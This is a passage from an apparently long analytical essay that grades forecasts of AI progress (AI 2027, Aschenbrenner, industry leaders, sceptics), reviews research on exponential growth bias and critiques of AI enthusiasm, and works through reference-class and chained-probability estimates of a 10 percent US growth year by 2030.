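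Research uplift also scored badly. After METR's first trial, the forecasters concluded that they had set its starting level too high. They thought that by the end of 2025 uplift had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. There was progress during 2025, but measured against the forecast, there seemed to be almost none.

The method of averaging also affects the score. The project averaged the results within each category and then across categories. If it had averaged the 15 individual predictions, seven of which concern computing power, the mean would have been 75 percent and the median 84 percent. At 84 percent, superintelligence would arrive in June 2028, eleven months earlier than at 65 percent. The project had a sensible reason for averaging by category, which was to keep the seven measures of computing power from outweighing everything else, but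 a grader who wanted an earlier date could have defended averaging the individual predictions.

By August 2026 the project's estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent. It rose partly because progress had sped up and partly because the authors had dropped expired predictions, including benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been much slower than predicted. They conceded that some predictions were clearly wrong. In the story, China's government has brought the country's AI companies together by mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much the public worries about AI.

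It counts in the authors' favour that they published their figures and marked themselves behind schedule, since people who grade their own forecasts can easily be lenient. An outside check produced a similar result. Johannes Haus, a consultant who has divided the story into 66 testable hypotheses, put the pace at about 70 percent until late 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an assessment by *MIT Technology Review*.

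The story looks more or less accurate depending on how its predictions are counted. A count from spring 2026 covered 53 predictions and found 27 confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 behind. The other 22 were only starting to emerge or couldn't yet be tested. The 27 successes were 51 percent of all the predictions, or 87 percent of the 31 with a clear result. The count also used the authors' own grading as one of its reference points, so it provides less independent support than it seems to.

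In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in the story. They all now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given such an AI a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

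So the same story was judged behind schedule in August and ahead of schedule in November. Much of the change comes from replacing an average of many indicators with a single one, the speed of research at the leading company. That indicator matters most for the later parts of the story, but it is also among the hardest to measure. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, which by the same arithmetic puts AI's own contribution between about 1.2 and 2.4. The authors say they published quickly and may have made errors. Their new date deserves attention, but the five-month figure is far more exact than the evidence supports.

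### Aschenbrenner's essay after two years

*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. A scorecard from the essay's second anniversary graded eight of its main predictions:

| Prediction | Grade in mid-2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
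| Computing power and better algorithms each add about half a power of ten a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, ahead of his figures |
| Freely available models fade, and secret algorithms protect America's lead | Wrong |
| AGI by 2027 | Open |
| A US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
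| Superintelligence and a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

Each trend adds half a power of ten a year, a factor of about 3.2, so together they multiply effective computing power tenfold a year. Nathan Delisle checked this part in detail after one year and found the pace roughly right. The essay was too optimistic about revenue. It sketched about $100 billion a year, but the highest estimate in Jamie Harris's March 2026 evaluation was about $60 billion.

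The one rating of "wrong" is debatable. The best freely available models were three to six months behind the proprietary ones, so they had not faded. But the very best models did remain secret, and a defender could say that Aschenbrenner meant only that. The scorecard uses the broader reading because his advice to guard the laboratories' secrets as a national priority depends on a lasting lead, and a lead of a few months supports it much less.

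"Strikingly plausible" is hard to score, as words used as probabilities usually are, because Aschenbrenner could later say it meant 20 percent or 60 percent. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, the Brier score is 0.64 for a 20 percent forecast and 0.16 for a 60 percent forecast.

### Company leaders

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts came somewhat closer. Todd finds that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. He also judges his own March 2025 forecasts too slow.

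Here is how some well-known statements have turned out. They are not a random sample, since people remember bold claims best.

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed, and still not true |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce and change what companies produce | 2025 | Partly right, mainly in programming |
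| Altman, June 2025 | AI systems that reach novel insights | 2026 | Right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Missed for programmers in general |
| Hassabis, early 2025 | DeepMind perhaps 18 months from solving a Millennium Prize problem | Mid-2026 | Nearly right, but OpenAI did it |

Todd's rule fits Amodei and Hassabis. Amodei said in autumn 2025 that AI already wrote about 90 percent of the code in many teams at Anthropic, so his forecast was right for the people he knew best but too early for everyone else. Hassabis's forecast, which many experts would have thought reckless, was off by a couple of months. Mayland had seen it and says that deciding whether to take Hassabis seriously was the biggest factor in his own forecast. He had expected other panelists to consider it too, but notes that some may never have seen it and that the Clay Institute's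 rules may have lowered their forecasts.

The rule fails badly for Musk's robotaxis, which are more than five years overdue. A Tesla robotaxi needs permission to operate and must handle rare events on real streets, while a proof only has to be correct. Musk's forecasts about AI's intelligence also missed, but by less. Altman's successful forecast about novel insights looks modest compared with his talk of a singularity, and he hedged his forecast about agents with "may".

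The leaders of AI companies also influence what they forecast. Altman's company built the system that made his forecast about insights come true, just as Kurzweil's company built his reading machine. Their forecasts partly describe their plans, and outsiders can learn from them because these leaders have seen unreleased models. But they are also raising money, which gives them a reason to name early dates. Amodei's largest forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025, his company, Anthropic, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. AI has reached that level in mathematics, but it would also have to do so in several laboratory sciences for the forecast to be fairly judged correct.

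### Sceptics

Forecasts by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, are easier to score than those of most sceptics because he sometimes gives dates. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, price wars, modest profits, no reliable fix for made-up answers and no massive advance. Most of this was right, except the prediction of no massive advance, because OpenAI announced o3 in December, with its twelvefold jump on FrontierMath.

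His longer forecasts look weaker. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks:

- Follow a film and explain the characters' motives.
- Answer questions about a novel reliably.
- Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

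Musk didn't take the bet. AI can now do the last task for many difficult proofs, and it is close to doing the film, novel and code tasks, although the words "reliably" and "bug-free" leave room for dispute. Only the kitchen task still looks far off. If Musk had taken the bet, Marcus would now be more likely to lose than win, with three years left.

Caplan, who had won all his settled bets, made a similar mistake when he judged a fast-moving technology by its current level, an error Kurzweil attributes to linear thinkers. In January 2023 an early version of ChatGPT earned a D on his economics exam, and he bet that no AI would get an A on five out of six of his exams before 2029. GPT-4 scored an A that March.

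Many sceptical remarks can't be scored. Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science", and the linguist Emily Bender called it "Big Tech fan fiction", as Newsroom America reports. Both descriptions could be fair even if every date in the story proved correct. Sceptics who forecast small economic effects have mostly chosen deadlines in the 2030s, so it is too early to test their best argument.

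### Which questions people get wrong

Sorted by subject, the errors form a clearer pattern than they do when sorted by forecaster.

| Type of question | Usual error | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks and mathematics | Too slow | Olympiad gold, Millennium Prize problems, time horizons |
| Revenue of AI companies | Too slow for 2025, too fast in Aschenbrenner's sketch | $16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion earned |
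| Adoption in the physical world | Too fast | Musk's robotaxis |
| Effects on society and politics | Too fast | Public concern about AI, China's response in *AI 2027* |

Developers can aim at a benchmark directly, and a better model raises the score on the day it comes out. The enthusiasts in the 2025 survey forecast benchmark scores well because they expected this. Revenue depends on customers, but a minority of heavy users can produce a lot of it, especially when companies pay for programming tools. Epoch AI cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful only at the slower rate pessimists predict. Revenue in 2025 is the best evidence against this view.

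Adoption on streets and in factories involves more people who can refuse it. Mayland compares capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Self-driving cars provided about 0.27 percent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. He assumed this share would double every year, reaching 2.2 percent in 2027 and 17 percent in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3 percent in 2027, which requires a doubling every seven or eight months. The 2027 figure will show whether experts who underestimated progress in mathematics overestimated the adoption of self-driving cars.

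The State of AI Report scored its own forecasts from 2018 to 2024, giving half credit for partial hits. It scored 75 percent on products and company behaviour and 63 percent on research, but 44 percent on hardware and 38 percent on both investment and geopolitics. The last two figures rest on only four forecasts each, so they could easily be due to chance. Many of the misses were right about the direction of change but wrong about the date. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chip makers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. This did not happen in 2019, but it had happened by 2022.

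Participants in the 2022 tournament also underestimated language models and overestimated hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines. Records like these justify moving most experts' dates for software abilities earlier and company leaders' dates for changes in the physical world years later. Growth of 10 percent in US output by 2030 would need both the software abilities and the physical changes. However, few questions about wider effects have been resolved so far, and nearly all of those concern AI systems much weaker than those of late 2026.

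## How the claims are received, and why

Few forecasts about society have been settled, so most people judge the claims by their own sense of what is plausible or by their opinion of the speaker. Hassabis expects AGI around 2028 or 2029, while the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects it in 2050. Many economists doubt that even very capable AI would transform the economy quickly. O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI researchers and economists disagree largely because AI researchers expect AGI, while most economists leave it out of their estimates. Opinion has moved towards the earlier dates. In 2020 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2062, and by April 2026 it was 2032.

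### What the public thinks

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences.

| Opinion | Public | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 15% |
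| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% |

In June 2025 half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37 percent in 2021. Such concern can come from believing part of the claims. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs on a large scale accepts much of the argument that it will change society, and rejects only the promise of shared abundance. Some experts worry too, with 38 percent of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey seeing at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

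Transcendence is even less popular. In 2013, Pew found that only a quarter of Americans thought the average person would live to 120 by 2050, and 56 percent would not want treatments to live that long. In 2021, 78 percent said they wouldn't want a brain implant that helped them process information faster. These answers matter for adoption because they show what people want, but they are weak evidence of what medicine or engineering can do.

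### Underestimating exponential growth

Believers often blame scepticism on poor intuition. According to the journalist Tom Sanders, Altman thinks AI is about to surprise people because their intuition lags behind reality. O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who considered the failure to understand exponential growth humanity's greatest shortcoming. Psychologists call this failure exponential growth bias, the tendency to see exponential growth as closer to a straight line than it is.

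In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of an exponential series and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that goes 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. It grows about 2.7-fold a year, so after five more years it reaches 22,026. If the true yearly growth factor is e^b, people answer as though it were:

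perceived growth factor = α e^(βb)

In the example, *b* is 1. Wagenaar and Sagaria found that *β*, the share of the growth rate that people take into account, was about 0.2 for most people when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw graphs. The other constant, *α*, varied from person to person. If *α* is 1, someone looking at the numbers expects the index to reach only about 400, and someone looking at a graph expects about 180. Even a straight line through the last two values would reach 613.

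*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that people don't extrapolate exponential growth any better when they are given more data points. They do better with falling series, which about a quarter of students extrapolated correctly in a study by Timmers and Wagenaar. A reader who can't picture a thousandfold rise in computing per dollar may find it easier to picture the price of the same computation falling from $1,000 to $1.

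Some participants in the early experiments may have answered too low because they expected the growth to slow, as it often does in real life. Most of those experiments gave people the first numbers of a series but not the rule behind them. McKenzie and Liersch avoided this problem in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* by telling 99 students exactly how much someone saves and at what interest rate. Saving $400 a month at 10 percent for 40 years produces about $2.4 million, but the median guess was $223,000. Students with calculators did no better, because most of them added 10 percent to the total deposits only once.

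Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in American household surveys from 1977 and 1983 that asked people what they would expect to repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expected to repay $1,200 might say 20 percent. The correct answer is 35 percent, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only at the start. McKenzie and Liersch report that 98 percent of respondents gave too low a rate. The more biased households borrowed more and saved less. But forgetting that a debt shrinks is a different mistake from misjudging exponential growth, as McKenzie and Liersch point out, so the 98 percent probably overstates how common the bias is.

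Levy and Tasoff later measured this bias more directly in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. They paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers about the value of investments and let them use any tools they liked. They estimate that 96 percent underestimated compound growth and about a third ignored compounding altogether. Better-educated people were no more accurate.

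The bias is therefore real and common, but these experiments can't show that any particular technology will keep growing exponentially. Take the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, which has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Levy and Tasoff's formula assumes that a person lets part of the growth compound and adds the rest as simple interest. The median person compounds 60 percent of it. If that also holds for growth this fast, four years look like this:

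| Assumption | Chip sales after four years |
| --- | --- |
| Growth continues, correct arithmetic | 39 times today's |
| Growth continues, median person's arithmetic | 15 times |
| Growth continues, no compounding | 7 times |
| Growth slows to 1.58-fold a year, correct arithmetic | About 6 times |

If growth slows, the person with the worst arithmetic comes closest to the right answer.

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, people could err both by underestimating exponential growth and by assuming it would continue. In March 2020, Americans guessed how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days. They underestimated the growth by 45.7 percent on average, according to *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. Recorded US cases were then doubling about every two days. At that pace, they would have exceeded the country's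 population before the end of April, but the count in mid-April was around 700,000. Bhide, in *Conflating Convenience with Correctness*, objects to epidemic forecasts on the same grounds and compares them with the exponential curves fitted to website visits during the internet bubble of 1999.

The way growth is presented can reverse the bias. In the experiment in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people underestimated future growth when shown a linear chart and overestimated it when shown a logarithmic one. Expressing growth as a doubling time makes underestimation less common but doesn't eliminate it. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, 90 percent of people guessed too low when told that infections grew 26 percent a day, compared with 67 percent when told that they doubled every three days.

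The bias also cannot explain why Jones and Tonetti are cautious, since their equations include exponential and even infinite growth. The researchers Sanders mentions expect computing power, energy and real-world complexity to slow AI down, and answering them requires evidence about those limits.

### The claims as religion

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Western engineers had long hoped to recover the perfection that Adam lost in the Fall. He traced this hope from medieval monks to space flight, genetic engineering and AI. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) made a closer comparison with early Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The people who wrote them felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular books on robotics and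 AI, where they had acquired the authority of science.

Kurzweil's claims resemble religious ones: the Singularity is near, an uploaded mind no longer needs a mortal body, and the "diligent and informed" live long enough to be saved. CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, reports that the theologian William Grassie calls the movement "a kind of secular religion". *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) extends the comparison to today's advocates of AI.

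Kurzweil answered the comparison to religion in *The Singularity Is Near*. He conceded some similarities, but said he had come to the subject as an inventor and hadn't been looking for a substitute for religion. His method also differs, since he publishes data and dated predictions that can be shown to be wrong.

Even if he had been looking for a religion, his forecasts could still be right. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. Radio astronomers settled the matter in the 1960s by detecting radiation left over from the early universe, and neither man's view of religion affected the result. Rejecting a claim because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy.

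Knowing where a belief comes from can still help us see where to look for selective reasoning. If fear of death drives the forecasts, the predicted dates should tend to fall just within the forecaster's expected lifetime. The writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on their collection of AI predictions and found little sign of it. Kurzweil's record is more suspicious. Born in 1948, he has kept his date for human-level AI since 1999 but has repeatedly postponed the date at which medicine will outpace ageing, the forecast that matters most to his own survival. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would slow clinical trials, so the postponements are a reason to check his medical evidence with particular care.

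### Political criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the purpose of AGI as well as to the promises made about it. Their 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* uses the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps developers evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

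In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker adds physical objections to ideas such as living on Mars and endless exponential growth. He argues that the promise of salvation through technology reduces social problems to technical ones and lets billionaires present the growth of their companies as a moral duty.

James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh replied to the TESCREAL argument in 2023, before the paper came out. They called it a conspiracy theory that lumps together people who disagree and leaves out transhumanism's left wing. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen embraced the label. The objection about lumping is a good one. Andreessen has written that slowing AI down will cost lives, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Becker's main targets, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which would ruin the companies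 whose growth the ideology supposedly serves.

Gebru and Torres might answer that both men exaggerate what AI will become, but that is a factual claim that the history of eugenics can't settle. Their questions about who gains power and who bears the harm would become more urgent if AGI arrived in 2029. Accepting forecasts of exponential progress doesn't require accepting the politics. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, expect AI to keep improving exponentially, but they criticize "effective accelerationism", the movement for unrestricted technological growth, for its blind faith in markets.

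### Who gains from being believed

Companies that need money have a reason to promise a transformation. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* mocks the seven trillion dollars that Altman reportedly wanted for this transformation. Altman made his "eve of the singularity" remark on a podcast produced by Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told shareholders in 2024 that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as humans would arrive within ten years. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Son may simply have acted on his beliefs, but SoftBank's tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI now give him a financial reason not to change them.

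Companies sometimes have money at stake in how AGI is defined. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft limited Microsoft's rights once OpenAI had reached AGI, so OpenAI could gain by declaring it early. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration. This is sensible because it takes the decision away from the company that profits.

Forecasters gain readers, donations and sometimes investors. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. He profits if investors come to share his view but, unlike most essayists, he loses money if he is wrong. Kokotajlo, by contrast, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, although he thought refusing would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal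 is good evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere forecaster can still assume too short a doubling time.

Critics also have books and newsletters to sell, and a reputation for scepticism is hard to give up once it has attracted an audience. The historian Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and turns them into warnings, which can serve both the company and the critic. Academic economists have less money at stake, but a cautious forecast rarely damages their careers if everyone else was wrong too.

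### How one chart entered politics

METR's chart of time horizons has drawn attention far beyond AI research. Nguyen and Fithian note that *The New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" in 2025 and compared the chart to Moore's law in 2026. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox says the chart is also a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report* and recommends it to policymakers who have time for only one indicator. Fox warns that exponential progress may arrive faster than intuition suggests, yet expected AI to manage week-long tasks only in 2028, whereas METR's November 2026 reading is already about a working week.

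The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt has compared the chart to the Keeling Curve, the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide that helped alert the world to climate change. Nguyen and Fithian object that carbon dioxide is a physical quantity, while a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on a choice of tasks. But they credit the chart with helping to start the campaign for slower AI development, whose supporters include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. By summer 2026 the idea of a slowdown was front-page news in the United States.

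Fictional scenarios have reached politicians too. The American vice president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*.

The chart's effect on investment is harder to establish. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it has convinced many people of AI's future returns, but they don't measure this. Investors also see revenue figures and product demonstrations, so heavy spending on data centres doesn't show that the chart persuaded them. If investors do rely on it, people are using the same trend to justify both buying shares in AI companies and asking governments to restrain those companies. That makes it hard to dismiss belief in the trend as a product of either side's interests.

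### Discounting for a speaker's interest

Someone who stands to gain from a claim can still present good evidence for it. Anyone can check Moore's component counts or reanalyze METR's public data, so readers don't need to trust these less because of who published them. Readers have more reason to be skeptical of what they must take on trust, such as an executive's impression of an unreleased model, and of how the evidence was chosen. A company that shows three rising curves may have left out others that didn't rise.

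For the part taken on trust, the useful question is how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a reader gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 20 percent chance, and then hears an executive predict it. The percentages here are only illustrative:

1. If the prediction is true, the executive would make it with a probability of 90 percent.
2. If it is false, the need to raise money makes the executive say it anyway with a probability of 60 percent.
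3. The reader's new probability is 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6), or 27 percent.

A researcher who knows as much as the executive but has nothing to sell might have an 80 percent chance of making the prediction if it is true and a 20 percent chance if it is false. Hearing it from this researcher would raise the reader's estimate of its probability from 20 to 50 percent. The executive's prediction should also raise the estimate, but by less.

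Ten executives making the same prediction may provide little more evidence than one, because they have the same incentive, read the same charts and listen to one another. A reader who treated their statements as independent would raise the estimate from 20 to 94 percent.

Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. If the executive in the example declined to predict AGI by 2029, the reader's estimate should fall from 20 to about 6 percent, because someone with so much to gain would usually have made the prediction. Altman's call for limits on self-improving AI looks like such a statement, since limits could slow his company down. They could also slow its rivals, so a reader would want to see whether he supports rules that would restrict OpenAI more than its competitors.

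The same calculation applies to sceptics. A critic who has called every new model overhyped would probably call the next one overhyped whether or not it was, so the remark should barely change anyone's estimate. If the critic also says that the model can't do a specific task, the reader can ignore the critic's motives and test the model on that task.

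## Combining the evidence into a probability

In the last example, the reader who heard an executive predict AGI started from 20 percent, a figure chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic. In a real assessment, the starting probability should come from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to show how often such things happen. For the test claim, that US real GDP grows by at least 10 percent in some calendar year up to 2030, the obvious class is past years of US growth.

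### Starting from past cases

The official series in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)* begins in 1930. Growth reached 10 percent only in 1934, 1936, 1941, 1942 and 1943. The highest rate since then was 8.7 percent, in 1950. Growth was 2.1 percent in 2025, according to a later release of the same series, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA)'s *Gross domestic product (line 1)*. Growth in 2026 will also fall short of 10 percent, leaving four years in which it could reach that rate, since output grew at annual rates of only 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 4.3 percent in the third (BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026)).

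Laplace's rule, in its general form, puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2) after *s* successes in *n* attempts. The answer depends heavily on where the count begins:

| Years counted | Years of 10% growth | Chance for 2027 | Chance for at least one year, 2027–2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1930–2026 | 5 of 97 | 6.1% | 22% |
| 1948–2026 | 0 of 79 | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The later start seems better because none of the fast years in the 1930s and 1940s came from a new technology. Those in the 1930s followed a collapse in which output fell 12.9 percent in 1932 alone, and those in the 1940s came from mobilizing for war.

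Laplace's rule works badly for things that have never happened, because it gives them a 50 percent chance at the first attempt. Applied to AGI from 1956, when AI research began, it implies a 91 percent chance of success within ten years. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaces it with a more general formula:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/*N* is the chance of success on the first trial and *n* is the number of failures so far. The number of "virtual successes", *v*, reflects how firmly the forecaster holds the initial estimate, so failures lower the estimate more slowly when *v* is higher. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

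For AGI, Davidson uses a central *N* of 300, sets *v* at 1 and counts each calendar year as a trial. That *N* is based on several loose comparisons, including how long scientific fields took to reach ambitious goals (a median of 75 years in 11 examples) and how often mathematicians settle notable conjectures (about one in 170 a year). After 64 failures, the chance for 2021 was 1/364 and the chance by 2036 was 4 percent, compared with 20 percent under Laplace's rule.

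The same inputs can be used for a narrower version of the test claim, in which AI causes the growth. With 70 failures by the end of 2026, the chance for the next four years is 1.1 percent, or 2.3 percent if *N* is 100. Counting trials in computing power instead of years would raise these figures, because computing power has grown so fast. This change raised Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4 to 15 percent.

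### Past cases or mechanisms

Davidson deliberately leaves out how close AI is to the goal and how fast it is getting there. A forecaster who reasons from mechanisms starts with that evidence and traces cause and effect through chips, algorithms, abilities and adoption.

Mathematics shows what considering mechanisms can add to a forecast based on past cases. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Past cases supported that date, since people had solved only one of the seven prize problems in a quarter of a century, but AI solved one within two years of the survey. However, Todd, like most forecasters, also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and counting past years of growth would have led to the same forecast.

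Causal stories are easy to make convincing because they leave out the obstacles nobody thought of. Past cases include the effects of such obstacles, but the estimate depends on which cases are chosen, and the choices above produced anything from 1 to 22 percent. The test claim depends on both what AI will be able to do and how fast an economy responds. Judging by the record so far, causal stories deserve more weight on the first question and past cases on the second.

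### Multiplying along the argument

The four-step argument offers a way to combine them. The first step, past growth, has already happened. The others need conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have come true. These inputs are illustrative:

1. AI's abilities keep growing at about their recent pace until the end of 2029: 70 percent.
2. If so, AI can do at least half of today's cognitive work by then: 40 percent.
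3. If both hold, US output grows by at least 10 percent in some year up to 2030: 30 percent.

The product is 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 8.4 percent. Changing one input at a time shows which deserves the most research:

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in abilities continues | 50% | 6.0% | 90% | 10.8% |
| AI can do half of cognitive work | 20% | 4.2% | 60% | 12.6% |
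| Output grows 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 50% | 14.0% |
| All three together | | 1.0% | | 27.0% |

The last step matters most because its highest plausible value is five times its lowest. The evidence on bottlenecks and adoption favours the lowest value, about one in ten.

The calculation so far allows only one route to the outcome, but AI could still reach the required level even if progress slows. If that has a 20 percent chance in the 30 percent of cases where progress slows, it adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8 points, for a total of 10.2 percent. The wording of the claim also doesn't require AI to be the cause. Including a 1 percent chance of a wartime boom or a rebound from a deep slump brings the total to 11.1 percent. If the last step has a 10 percent chance instead of 30 percent, the total is 4.4 percent.

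### How chains mislead

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiply ten probabilities and get 0.4 percent. They define transformative AGI strictly, as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Their steps include new algorithms (60 percent), cheap robots (60 percent), running costs below $25 an hour (16 percent) and no derailment by war (70 percent).

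They admit that any ten-step product is "almost fated" to be low. If they were somewhat too doubtful at every step and the doubt should be halved, so that 60 percent becomes 80 and 90 becomes 95, the product rises thirtyfold, to 12 percent. Small errors in the same direction compound, and people tend to give middling probabilities to anything they are unsure of, so a sceptic can lower almost any estimate by listing more steps.

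The best-known failure of this kind is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts how Silver divided the race into six stages, gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied that Trump had a 25 percent chance of winning, while prediction markets put it at 75 percent. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances at the next one should be higher.

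Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can greatly underestimate the chance that all of them succeed. Imagine two equally likely worlds, a fast one in which each of three steps has an 80 percent chance and a slow one in which each has 20 percent. Each step has a 50 percent chance overall, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. The true probability that all three succeed is the average of 0.8³ and 0.2³, which is 26 percent. Success at the first step is evidence of being in the fast world, so the second step should get 68 percent if the first succeeds, and the third should get 76 percent if both do.

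Some steps also turn out to be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver had listed as a stage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they kept their steps generic for this reason, and that they conditioned the probability of each step on the earlier ones. For example, they put the risk of war higher in a world close to AGI.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a correct result if the probabilities are correct, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted on Arbital, goes too far in calling the method doomed. We can't tell from one memorable failure how often such chains mislead. Listing many routes to an outcome can cause the opposite error, since ten independent routes at 3 percent each combine to 26 percent. Three or four steps, with alternative routes added, are usually enough.

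### Averaging the methods and allowing for error

Davidson combined several methods by giving each a weight. His central case gives 30 percent each to counting trials in years, in researchers' work and in computing power, which put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 4, 8 and 15 percent respectively. The remaining 10 percent goes to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The weighted average is 8.1 percent, close to his published 8 percent.

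The type of average matters when estimates are far apart. The judges of the contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders entered had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. The ordinary mean of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4 percent and the judges' upper figure of 45 percent is 23 percent. The geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) gives 5 percent, because an estimate near zero pulls it down strongly. The ordinary mean is safer when one method is known to give estimates that are too low, such as multiplying a long chain of probabilities.

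For the test claim, the record since 1948 gives a probability of 4.8 percent, Davidson's formula gives 1.1 percent, and the chain with the cautious last step gives 4.4 percent. Their mean is 3.4 percent. A crowd forecast is harder to include. In July 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *What will be the highest level of annual GDP growth* (2020) was 6.1 percent growth in the best US year before 2030, but the question's period includes the rebound of 2021, when growth was already about 6 percent. Forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of growth above 7.1 percent and a 3.5 percent chance of growth above 30 percent, so their probability for 10 percent growth lies between 3.5 and 25 percent.

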